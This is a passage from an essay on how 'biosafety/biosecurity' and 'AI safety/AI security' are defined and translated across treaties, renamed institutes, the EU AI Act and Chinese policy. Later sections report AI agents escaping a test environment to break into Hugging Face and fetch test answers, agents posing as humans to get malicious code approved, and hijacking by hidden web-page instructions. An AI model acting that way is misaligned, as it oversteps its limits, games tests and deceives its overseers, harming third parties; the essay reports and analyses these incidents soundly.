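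Gary Burns, who managed biosafety and biosecurity at the drug company AstraZeneca, had spoken on a panel at the August meeting. His article quotes the two definitions, which distinguish the terms, but soon afterwards he tells readers that "biosafety" will also mean biosecurity for the rest of the article, because he thought good biosecurity grew out of good biosafety.

Later documents connected with the treaty vary in how closely they follow the 2008 consensus. A list of the common understandings that members reached between 2007 and 2010, available from the OSCE, a European security organisation, refers readers to the 2008 report for biosafety and biosecurity. A paper for the 2011 review conference, published by the United Nations, asks states to ensure the "safety and security" of agents in laboratories and during transport to prevent unauthorised access, which is a purpose of biosecurity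 alone under the Geneva definitions. An article on the treaty from IDSA, an Indian defence institute, puts natural disease under biosafety, although it falls outside biosafety in both versions of the 2008 definitions.

It is unclear whether the treaty's current working group relies on the 2008 definitions. Its task is to find ways of strengthening the Convention, and its mandate, as set out in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), provides for annual meetings from 2023 to 2026. According to CBW Events, which reports daily on the talks, the chair sent members a draft of possible measures in July 2025, some of which might be legally binding. If members ever make laboratory biosecurity a binding duty, they will need a firmer definition than those of 2008, which they adopted on the understanding that they did not decide anything.

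### The case for an elastic word

Definitions failed to settle the matter, which fits Rappert's argument that people give "biosecurity" its meaning by using it. He argues that much of the word's usefulness has come from its "plasticity". A loose word helps people put separate activities under one name, agree on shared plans, present themselves as experts and ask for money. At the Australian symposium in February 2008, some speakers argued for more government funding. Rappert accepts that this plasticity can also cause confusion.

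American aid programmes give his argument some support. The State Department set up its Biosecurity Engagement Program in 2006. According to the United States' *Overview of Major International Biosecurity Activities Since the 2003 Intersessional Meeting* (2008), the programme dealt with materials at risk of accidental release as well as intentional misuse. A laboratory could therefore get help preventing accidents from a programme with "biosecurity" in its name. By December 2008 the United States was working with more than 40 countries on biosecurity.

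That mattered to the scientists in Kampala. Some laboratories in East Africa reportedly worked with haemorrhagic fever viruses but kept no record of which ones they held or who handled them. Ben Steyn, a South African defence adviser, told the workshop that everyday diseases were a far greater danger to Africa than biological weapons. He thought that training scientists to work safely would also protect well enough against theft, at a cost the region could afford. A funder that strictly separated biosafety from biosecurity might find his proposal hard to classify.

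People with little power can also use a loosely defined word to raise their own complaints. At the Australian and Ugandan meetings, some participants argued that companies and health agencies in Europe and North America undermined "biosecurity" by collecting disease samples from poorer countries without sharing the benefits. Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples abroad in 2006 until it received concessions. Under the Geneva definition, the complaint would not be about biosecurity, and a chair could have ruled it off topic.

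It is harder to show that the word itself brought these groups together. Governments spent heavily on biological threats after 2001, and the money would probably have attracted many of the same people under another name. The Geneva meeting is only a partial test, because Avramchev invited the 37 outside organisations, including 11 from the private sector, before the discussion produced its narrow definition. We therefore can't tell from it whether a narrowly defined word would have attracted fewer people.

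Rappert's co-editor, Chandré Gould, argued that the association of "biosecurity" with bioterrorism had led some scientists to reject the word and to resist dealing with the underlying issues.

### The cost of confusion

The Geneva talks on biosafety and biosecurity were due to end by Wednesday lunchtime but ran until halfway through Thursday morning. Some of the discussion of scientific oversight, education and codes of conduct therefore moved to the last day, when many campaigners and outside experts had left. That topic drew only 26 statements and presentations, and McLaughlin was unsure whether an earlier slot would have attracted more. The dispute over the two words explains only part of the delay, since many speakers used the session to describe their own laws and laboratories.

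Confusion may harm laboratories more than diplomats. Teck Mean Chua, president of the Asia-Pacific Biosafety Association, wrote in the article by Burns and colleagues that organisations new to the subject often received conflicting advice about biosafety and biosecurity, and he wanted simpler and more consistent messages. He did not say how much of the conflict came from the words themselves, but they can't have helped, since a manager told only to "improve biosecurity" doesn't know whether to change the locks, train the staff or repair the drains.

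Rappert's argument is stronger for the names of conferences and funding programmes than for instructions. An organiser benefits when vets, virologists and police officers all think a forum is for them, and they can sort out their differences once they arrive. Someone who has to spend a budget or obey a rule needs to know which meaning applies. It would often be enough to add an adjective, like Koblentz's in "laboratory biosecurity", or to state the intended meaning, as Andersson and colleagues advise. The Geneva delegates did something similar when they added "in the context of the Convention".

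## AI safety and AI security in English: the renamed institutes

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, officials defined their terms, as the delegates in Geneva had. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), uses "AI safety" to cover both deliberate and accidental harms from AI. "AI security" means protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. DSIT offered these only as working definitions because people disagreed about several of the terms.

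Under these definitions, "safety" means protecting people from AI and "security" means protecting AI from people, much like the laboratory mnemonic about germs. The match isn't exact, because DSIT's "AI safety" also covered terrorists asking a chatbot for help with a weapon.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Under the 2023 definition, "AI security" meant keeping hackers out of AI companies, but ministers were using a second meaning, protecting the country from harmful uses of AI. Four months later the United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name, but replaced it with "standards and innovation".

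### What changed in Britain

The institute tests advanced AI models, the trained systems behind products such as chatbots. It isn't a regulator and doesn't decide whether companies may release these models. It kept most of its four original testing priorities when it was renamed.

| Priority in 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Abilities that malicious people could use, for example in cybercrime or weapons | Kept, with a new team on criminal misuse |
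| Effects on society, including bias, manipulation and harm to democracy | Bias left; research on how AI influences people continued |
| Whether a system's safeguards and computer security work | Kept |
| Loss of human control over AI | Kept |

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study risks such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team at the institute would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

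Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, in which DSIT listed biased outputs and discrimination among the harms to test for and suggested research on bias in training data. Both men could still have been right about what the staff were doing, if little of the planned work on bias had been done. Free speech was not one of the four priorities, so ruling it out was a smaller change.

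Ten days later Kyle explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) assigned work on bias to other programmes in his department. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The new name therefore didn't restrict the institute's work to human wrongdoers, although all the examples in the announcement involved them.

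The institute's later work confirms this. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists autonomous systems, control and alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, among the institute's research areas. By February 2026 the institute's Alignment Project had about £27 million for some 60 research projects, including £5.6 million from the AI company OpenAI. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes alignment as crucial for the "security" of advanced AI, although many researchers would call it central to AI safety.

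Some of the work on society also continued. The AI Security Institute's research areas include "human influence", and it has published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

Outsiders read the new name in different ways. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* took it as a turn towards computer security. This is reasonable if "AI security" has its 2023 meaning, but it leaves out biological weapons. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* saw a significant departure from the original mandate. The government had encouraged that reading by announcing, on the same day, an agreement with the AI company Anthropic meant to help the economy grow. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* to the partnership with a Ministry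 of Defence laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence. It argued that such systems could themselves endanger national security.

British officials still use the older word, "safety". In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that Britain needed an organisation "to test the safety of AI", referring to the AI Security Institute. Three months earlier he had signed an agreement for the institute to share research with Australia's AI Safety Institute. According to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two will exchange findings on the same subjects, including AI's use in cyberattacks, so their staff may do the same work despite the institutes' different names.

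### Two new names in Washington

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The heading of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

Lutnick wanted the renamed center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also investigate foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems. Two of his three examples of risks, cybersecurity and biosecurity, are names for protection, an ambiguity that Rappert noticed in "biosecurity" in 2008.

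Lutnick also used "national security" in two ways in the statement. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, then promising that American AI would stay secure by national security standards.

The centre remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the commerce department. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would be industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presents this as the institute's core mission continuing under another name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) argued that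 the government was shifting its focus from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition with other countries.

Each had a point, since testing continued but Lutnick's examples mostly concerned hostile people and governments, which don't obviously include an AI system that escapes its owner's control. By October 2026 the centre had returned to this old AI safety problem, helping to write guidance on AI systems that act without instructions.

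By then the centre had a third name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order exempts statutes and doesn't require agencies to alter old documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

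The order adds another false friend. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. American officials must now use almost the same word wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence", even for ordinary systems. A search of recent federal guidance for "AI safety" or "AI security" may therefore find nothing, even if the guidance covers both.

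A change of name may also matter less than money and staff. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought the centre might gain influence and perhaps funding. The headline still called it a "center for AI safety", although the government had left "safety" out of the centre's last two names.

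### What the two terms mean

"AI safety" has at least four meanings in English, and "AI security" has two.

| Term | What it means | A problem it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Preventing accidents | A medical system misreads an X-ray because of a blemish on the image |
| AI safety | Preventing misaligned behaviour | A system breaks its owner's rules to get a better score |
| AI safety | Preventing misuse | Someone uses a chatbot to help design a weapon |
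| AI safety | Preventing all harms from AI | Any of the above, or a recruitment tool that discriminates |
| AI security | Protecting AI systems | A thief copies a company's model |
| AI security | Protecting a country from AI | A hostile group uses AI to attack a power station |

History partly explains the range. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace "AI safety" to worries in the mid-2000s about whether people could control future superintelligent systems. In 2016 a widely read paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, applied the term to accidents in machine learning and treated security as a separate, related field. By 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* also included malicious use under the term. Kyle cited this safety report in his letter to defend the Security Institute's remit.

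Lin and colleagues want to restore the distinction between accidents and attacks. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may garble. As a safety measure, she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If Bob's calculation gives a different number, he knows that something went wrong. But an eavesdropper who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice and Bob need a security measure, in this case a code based on a secret key.

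Misuse is harder to classify. If a chatbot writes a convincing fake bank letter for a fraudster, the harm is intentional, so it doesn't fit the definition of safety well. It doesn't fit the definition of security either, because nobody has stolen, altered or disabled the model. Lin and colleagues discuss deliberate misuse under security, yet they also list a chatbot's avoidance of harmful instructions under safety. The British government's newer meaning of "security" covers the letter, since the government gave fraud as an example.

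In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two fields by what each tries to protect. Safety deals with the bad consequences of AI failures, and security with protecting particular parts or properties of a system. They apply this distinction to the debate about "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. If a jailbreak produces only information that any library has, someone concerned with consequences may not mind, but someone responsible for the safeguard will still want to fix it. Qi and colleagues noted that their distinction was compatible with the definitions the British institute then used. Nine months later the government renamed the institute, after which the distinction matched its use of the terms much less closely.

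*Security-First AI* (2025) uses "AI security" to cover "internal corruptions" as well as attacks from outside. Under that definition, training data damaged by a faulty disk might be a security problem, but Lin and colleagues would class it as a safety problem. Both papers put bias and the long-term dangers of advanced AI under safety. The British institute has dropped bias but still covers the long-term dangers, now under the name "security", so neither paper's definitions match its remit.

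### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions, such as running programs, with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had intended them to stay inside a closed test environment. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said the agents had exploited weaknesses in that environment and retrieved answers to the test from Hugging Face.

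The newspaper describes two experimental agents that ran on GPT-5.6-Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and on a model that the company did not name and has since taken offline. OpenAI said it had given the models broader capabilities than usual to measure how well they could hack.

This was a security breach for Hugging Face, because someone else's software had entered its systems without permission, and a safety failure for OpenAI, because its agents had done something that nobody wanted them to do. OpenAI's own security also failed, though in an unusual way, since the agents got through its barriers from the inside. The incident was therefore a matter of both safety and security, and which comes first depends on whose systems one is responsible for.

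Lin and colleagues' definitions give a less complete answer. They class harm from misaligned objectives as a safety problem, which describes OpenAI's side well. Their examples of adversaries are all people: hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. Hugging Face faced an adversary in practice, but none of these had attacked it. The British government would have less trouble, because Kyle's letter covers both cyberattacks and risks from the models themselves.

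OpenAI's account, as The Indian Express paraphrases it, mixes the vocabularies of security and safety. It uses "vulnerabilities", the security specialists' word for weaknesses that attackers exploit, and "unintended", which safety engineers use to describe malfunctions.

In October 2026 American agencies introduced a term for such events that contains neither "safety" nor "security". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that break their operator's limits or controls. The NSA is an American intelligence agency, and CISA protects the country's computer networks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while an AI system is the source of a control incident.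 The Hugging Face intrusion seems to be a clear case of both. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, but the test did not include breaking into another company.

The new term "control incident" doesn't cover an agent that obeys instructions an attacker hid in a web page, because the agencies treat the action as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. Mitiga would benefit from wider concern about hijacked agents, but the objection is fair from a victim's point of view, since the damage may be identical to that of a control incident. The agencies presumably exclude these cases because an agent that obeys an attacker needs a different fix from one that breaks the rules unprompted.

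NIST may divide incidents in yet another way in its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That would put the fraudster's letter in the same part as the misread X-ray, whereas sorting by intent would separate them.

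### Germs and agents

In 2023 Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels" for its models, loosely based on the biosafety levels that set containment rules for laboratories. But the third level required strong protection against theft of the model, which in a laboratory would count as biosecurity rather than biosafety. Lin and colleagues instead compare safety to a building's sound structure and security to its locks, and they credit Qi and colleagues with comparisons to aviation and nuclear power.

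A pathogen has no aims, so the virus at Pirbright did not search for the defective pipe through which it probably escaped. OpenAI's agents, however, found and used weaknesses in their test environment. They were more like the eavesdropper on Alice's message than the noise, although nobody had sent them to attack. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit gaps in their controls, much as engineers plan for burglars.

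Germs can evolve to get around defences. Bacteria become resistant to drugs, and flu viruses change enough to escape last year's vaccine. But evolution works through random changes over many generations, while an AI agent can try one method and, if it fails, choose another within a single test.

Unlike a virus, an agent may also deceive people. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its own cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get a person to approve malicious code it had written for a live website. The attempt failed. Narayan called the actions "deliberate" and "deceptive", according to The Indian Express.

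The closest laboratory comparison to an AI agent is a trusted employee, such as Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent can be both the dangerous material and the insider who lets it out. Ivins was separate from the anthrax, so the laboratory could vet him and lock up the anthrax.

Some AI accidents look more like Pirbright. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It blamed misconfigured test environments. TechRadar's article on the American guidance adds that a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the testers had told the models that they were in an offline simulation. The intrusions were real, but it would be strange to say that the models meant to break into real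 organisations.

With AI, "was it intentional?" can therefore be a question about the developers, the users or the agent. At Hugging Face, no person seems to have wanted the intrusion, though the agents were pursuing a goal that led them to it. The traveller who smuggled a mango into Auckland also broke the rules without meaning to do harm, but a court could ask what he knew. People disagree about whether an AI agent knows anything in the sense a court would need.

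Border biosecurity avoids much of this difficulty, because an inspector destroys infested fruit whatever the traveller intended. A company in Hugging Face's position likewise has to shut the agents out before it can establish why they broke in. The cause matters more for preventing the next intrusion. The police can arrest a hacker who directed the agents, but if the agents were acting on their own, their developer has to change how it trains and contains them.

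## AI safety in French, German and Chinese texts

"KI-Sicherheitsinstitut" is a literal German translation of both "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute". Britain's change from the first name to the second is therefore lost in German unless the writer also gives the English. The same happens in Chinese if the translator uses "anquan" for both words. French could mark the difference with "sûreté" and "sécurité", but French-speaking governments tend to use "sécurité" for both meanings when writing about AI.

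So the ambiguity of "Biosicherheit" and "shengwu anquan" can also arise in texts about AI. How much it matters depends mostly on whether the text defines its terms and whether the translation is binding.

### The AI Act in three languages

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. As with the EU's Animal Health Law, every language version has equal force. The English version lists "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights among the law's aims. The French version of the *AI Act* uses "sécurité" for "safety" here, and the German version (European Union, 2024) uses "Sicherheit" in the matching recital, which is part of the law's preamble.

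| Passage | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general aim | Safety | Sécurité | Sicherheit |
| AI Act, parts that prevent accidents | Safety component | Composant de sécurité | Sicherheitsbauteil |
| AI Act, protection of systems from attackers | Cybersecurity | Cybersécurité | Cybersicherheit |
| AI Act, field outside its scope | National security | Sécurité nationale | Nationale Sicherheit |
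| AI Act, definition of systemic risk | Safety, public security | Sûreté, sécurité publique | Sicherheit, öffentliche Sicherheit |
| Code of Practice, chapter title | Safety and Security | Sûreté et sécurité (unofficial) | No official version |

French "sécurité" was the obvious choice for safety as a general aim, because EU product law already uses "sécurité des produits" for product safety. Protection against attackers also presents little difficulty for translators. French and German keep the same noun and add "cyber", while English switches from "safety" to "security".

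German also uses an adjective to mark national security. In its German questions and answers about the Act, the European Commission explains that the rules do not cover systems that serve only the military, defence or "nationale Sicherheit". The Act also uses Sicherheit without the adjective for something it protects, and a careful reader should be able to tell the two meanings apart.

The definition of systemic risk is more awkward to translate, because it lists "safety" and "public security" side by side. The French drafters used "sûreté" for "safety", presumably to avoid writing "la sécurité, la sécurité publique". The German drafters had no second noun, so they used "Sicherheit" in both terms. The French text therefore translates "safety" as "sécurité" in Article 1 but as "sûreté" in this definition.

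Misreading the term "safety component" could cost money. Suppose a waterworks uses one AI system to shut down pumps before a pipe bursts and another to detect hackers on its network. The first is a safety component, which the Act treats as high-risk and subjects to heavy testing and record-keeping duties. An English-speaking manager would be unlikely to call the second one a safety component, but a French manager might well call both a "composant de sécurité", and the German term "Sicherheitsbauteil" is no clearer.

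The drafters closed this gap in recital 55, which says that components meant solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. A manager in Lyon who reads the recital should reach the same answer as one in Dublin. A manager who relies on the word alone might do much unnecessary paperwork for the hacker detector, though no such mistake has been documented.

### A code published only in English

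The Code of Practice covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the voluntary code to help companies comply with the AI Act. It was published on 10 July 2025. Its "Safety and Security" chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

The chapter classes training a model to refuse dangerous requests as a safety measure, and protecting the model from theft or unauthorised access as a security measure. Safety therefore includes stopping misuse, as it did in the British government's 2023 definitions.

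The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* exists officially only in English, so there are no official French and German versions to compare with it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group that reproduces the chapter on its website, offers AI-generated translations and warns that they are not official. The Commission published *Leitlinien zum Umfang der Verpflichtungen für Anbieter von KI-Modellen mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck* (2025), its guidelines on which companies have duties, in all 24 official EU languages. A German company can therefore read in German whether it has duties, but has to read in English how to fulfil them under the Code.

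In German, the chapter title "Safety and Security" would translate word for word as "Sicherheit und Sicherheit". A translator would have to keep the English or use another noun for one of the two, such as "Schutz" (protection). French is easier because it has two nouns. *Code of practice for general purpose AI models*, a notice from Enssib, a French school for librarians, says the chapter is about "la sûreté et la sécurité". If the words are in the same order as in English, "sûreté" is safety and "sécurité" is security.

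The French text uses "sûreté" for safety and "sécurité" for security, as the nuclear industry does. Most French-speaking laboratories do the reverse, using "biosécurité" for biosafety and "biosûreté" for biosecurity. One recital of the English chapter mentions "biosecurity risks", so a translator who followed laboratory usage would write "biosûreté" in a text where "sûreté" on its own means safety.

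Publishing only in English avoids these problems and probably does little harm. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and such companies employ lawyers who read English. Publishing only in English wouldn't help a small firm that relied on an AI-generated translation, but few small firms build the models these duties cover.

English readers can also lose the distinction between safety and security. The Commission's page on the Code summarises the legal obligations as "safety, transparency and copyright", omitting "security", although the longest chapter is titled "Safety and Security".

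### Sûreté or sécurité

French names of institutions and reports usually use "sécurité" for "safety". French speakers generally call the *International AI Safety Report* the *Rapport international sur la sécurité de l'IA*. Canada's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, is the Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. Canada's health agency similarly uses "biosécurité" for laboratory biosafety.

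The Canadian institute's English abbreviation is CAISI, which the renamed American centre also used until September 2026. French writers could avoid confusing the two by using the Canadian institute's French abbreviation, ICSIA.

France announced its own body, INESIA, in January 2025. The initials stand for Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, and English accounts often render "sécurité" as "security". The institute brings together existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency and a laboratory that tests products, so either English word describes part of its work. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps run it, so "security" is a natural guess. But France also joined the international network of AI safety institutes, and someone searching for its French member under "safety" might miss INESIA.

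French usage follows no consistent rule, but texts that use only one word nearly always use "sécurité", whether the English is "safety" or "security". In the two examples that use both words, the definition of systemic risk and the library notice, "sûreté" means safety. Two examples are weak evidence, and a writer who had learned the terms in a virus laboratory would probably have used "sûreté" for security and "sécurité" for safety.

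### What China's framework covers

A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The Chinese title is "Rengong zhineng anquan zhili kuangjia" (人工智能安全治理框架), where "rengong zhineng" means artificial intelligence. The framework is guidance, not law.

The committee translated "anquan" as "safety" in the document's English title, but its own English name contains "Cybersecurity", for the Chinese "wangluo anquan". Some English-speaking commentators write "AI Security Governance Framework" instead.

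The contents don't settle the question. The first version separates risks within the technology from risks in its use. The first group includes models that give unreliable answers or discriminate, as well as models that attackers steal or corrupt with false data. The second includes fraud, cyberattacks, help with making biological or chemical weapons, AI that escapes human control, and "information cocoons", feeds that show people only what they already like. The 2025 version adds a group for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots.

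The framework therefore covers every common English meaning of "AI safety" and both meanings of "AI security". Like the Biosecurity Law, it is broad as much because of the topics it lists as because of the word it uses. The drafters could have divided the subject with a term like "anbao", but they sorted the risks by where they arise.

English translations of "anquan" can vary even within a sentence. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for stronger "wangluo anquan" and for a system to supervise "rengong zhineng anquan", immediately after a passage on "shengwu anquan". The official English translation renders "wangluo anquan" as "cybersecurity" and "rengong zhineng anquan" as "the safety of artificial intelligence". Each choice is reasonable, but together they hide from English readers that the Chinese terms share the word "anquan".

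In February 2024 the same committee issued basic "anquan" requirements for generative AI services, which produce text or images. The committee's English title uses "security", while a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses "safety". The first group of risks in the document is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The title "Basic Safety Requirements" could therefore mislead a British engineer, who would hardly expect the document to cover political content.

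Specialists on Chinese AI policy, among them Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, warn English readers about the double meaning of "anquan". Readers may assume that "AI safety" in an official Chinese document refers to losing control of advanced systems when the passage concerns censorship, or they may assume that it always refers to censorship or state power and miss the passages on loss of control. Sheehan argued in 2024 that Chinese concern about severe risks from advanced AI was growing quickly and had begun to reach the leadership, a change that readers making the second mistake would have missed.

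Readers can easily avoid misreading the framework's title by checking the risks the document lists. A slogan or a one-line summary of a speech is easier to misread because it may give no context for the word "anquan".

### A dialogue with two names

In late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington that their governments would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "Zhong-Mei rengong zhineng duihua", or China-US AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

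Translation did not cause this mismatch. Chinese has an exact equivalent for "artificial intelligence" and a term for superintelligence, "chaoji zhineng" (超级智能), so translators could have matched the names in either direction. The American name came from Trump, who had told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial intelligence" undersold the technology and that "super intelligence" sounded much better and was more accurate, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026). He hoped other countries would adopt the name.

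The White House went further and announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI". The Hong Kong news service etnet (2026) noted that the Chinese account of the meeting did not follow the American wording. When a journalist asked about this on 26 September, China's foreign ministry (2026) replied that it took the American position seriously and respected the American term. Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) gives much the same answer in English.

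Respecting the term did not commit the ministry to using it. The ministry added that countries could discuss the matter and seek consensus as the technology developed, which suggests that it did not think a consensus existed. It used "rengong zhineng" throughout the answer. Two days later its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The published texts don't show whether Xi accepted the new name in conversation or the White House overstated what he said.

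The governments disagreed over the name, but The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that their statements described the outcomes in similar terms. Both mentioned a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither name mentions safety or security, so the double meaning of "anquan" did not contribute to the disagreement, though the newspaper put "safety" in its headline.

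In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu describes almost the opposite case, where a shared term hid a disagreement over policy. After an earlier summit, in May 2026, both governments spoke of "strategic stability", but she found that Washington presented it as a set of practical deals and Beijing as a doctrine. The names of the AI talks, by contrast, make the two sides look further apart than they were.

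### What happened to the talks

The Chinese and American governments counted their meetings on AI differently. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had already held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak, drawing on the American account, reported that the first talks would take place in November.

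Translation added to the confusion. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as telling an audience on 10 November that the United States had begun "establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". In Sputnik's Chinese edition (2026), he speaks of a new round of dialogue on rengong zhineng. The English wording suggests that no dialogue existed before, while the Chinese implies that one was continuing. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) then reported that Bessent had confirmed preparations for a new round. It may have relied on a similar translation, or on something else he said.

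Bessent used "SI" to mean AI in general. The Chinese edition translates it well as "rengong zhineng" (artificial intelligence), but the English edition wrongly explains it in brackets as "superintelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using SI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement included this. There is therefore no Chinese wording to compare with his. Even in English the promise varies in strength, since the headline's "human control" means more than being "involved".

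The same report shows how the American term can confuse Americans. It uses "SI" for ordinary AI, then quotes a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence", by which she meant superintelligence in the researchers' older sense. A reader who had just learned that SI is the new word for AI might easily think she wanted to ban ordinary AI such as chatbots, though nobody is known to have made that mistake.

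On 24 November, before the next round of the dialogue, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese news magazine Caixin that the round cover what developers must do before they release a system. United Daily News gave the date of that round as 27 November. There is no sign that the dispute over the name delayed anything. Its documented effects are a journalist's question, a short official answer and some inconsistent news reports.

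### What counts as an incident

The word "incident" could cause more trouble than either name. The Chinese statement uses "shijian" (事件), an ordinary and adequate translation. But journalists have described the planned arrangement as anything from a channel for incidents to a "crisis hotline", and United Daily News wrote of major emergencies, a much higher threshold. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the governments' text defined the word at all. A stolen model, a break-in by an AI system and a market crash could all qualify as incidents.

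Specialists have suggested different thresholds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gives the example of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The intrusion into Hugging Face would fit Triolo's example but may not be serious enough to meet Chan's threshold.

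His colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks using AI, which is the old distinction between safety and security. A hotline is most useful when the affected government can't tell which kind of incident it is facing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an agent inside its infrastructure was not part of an attack.

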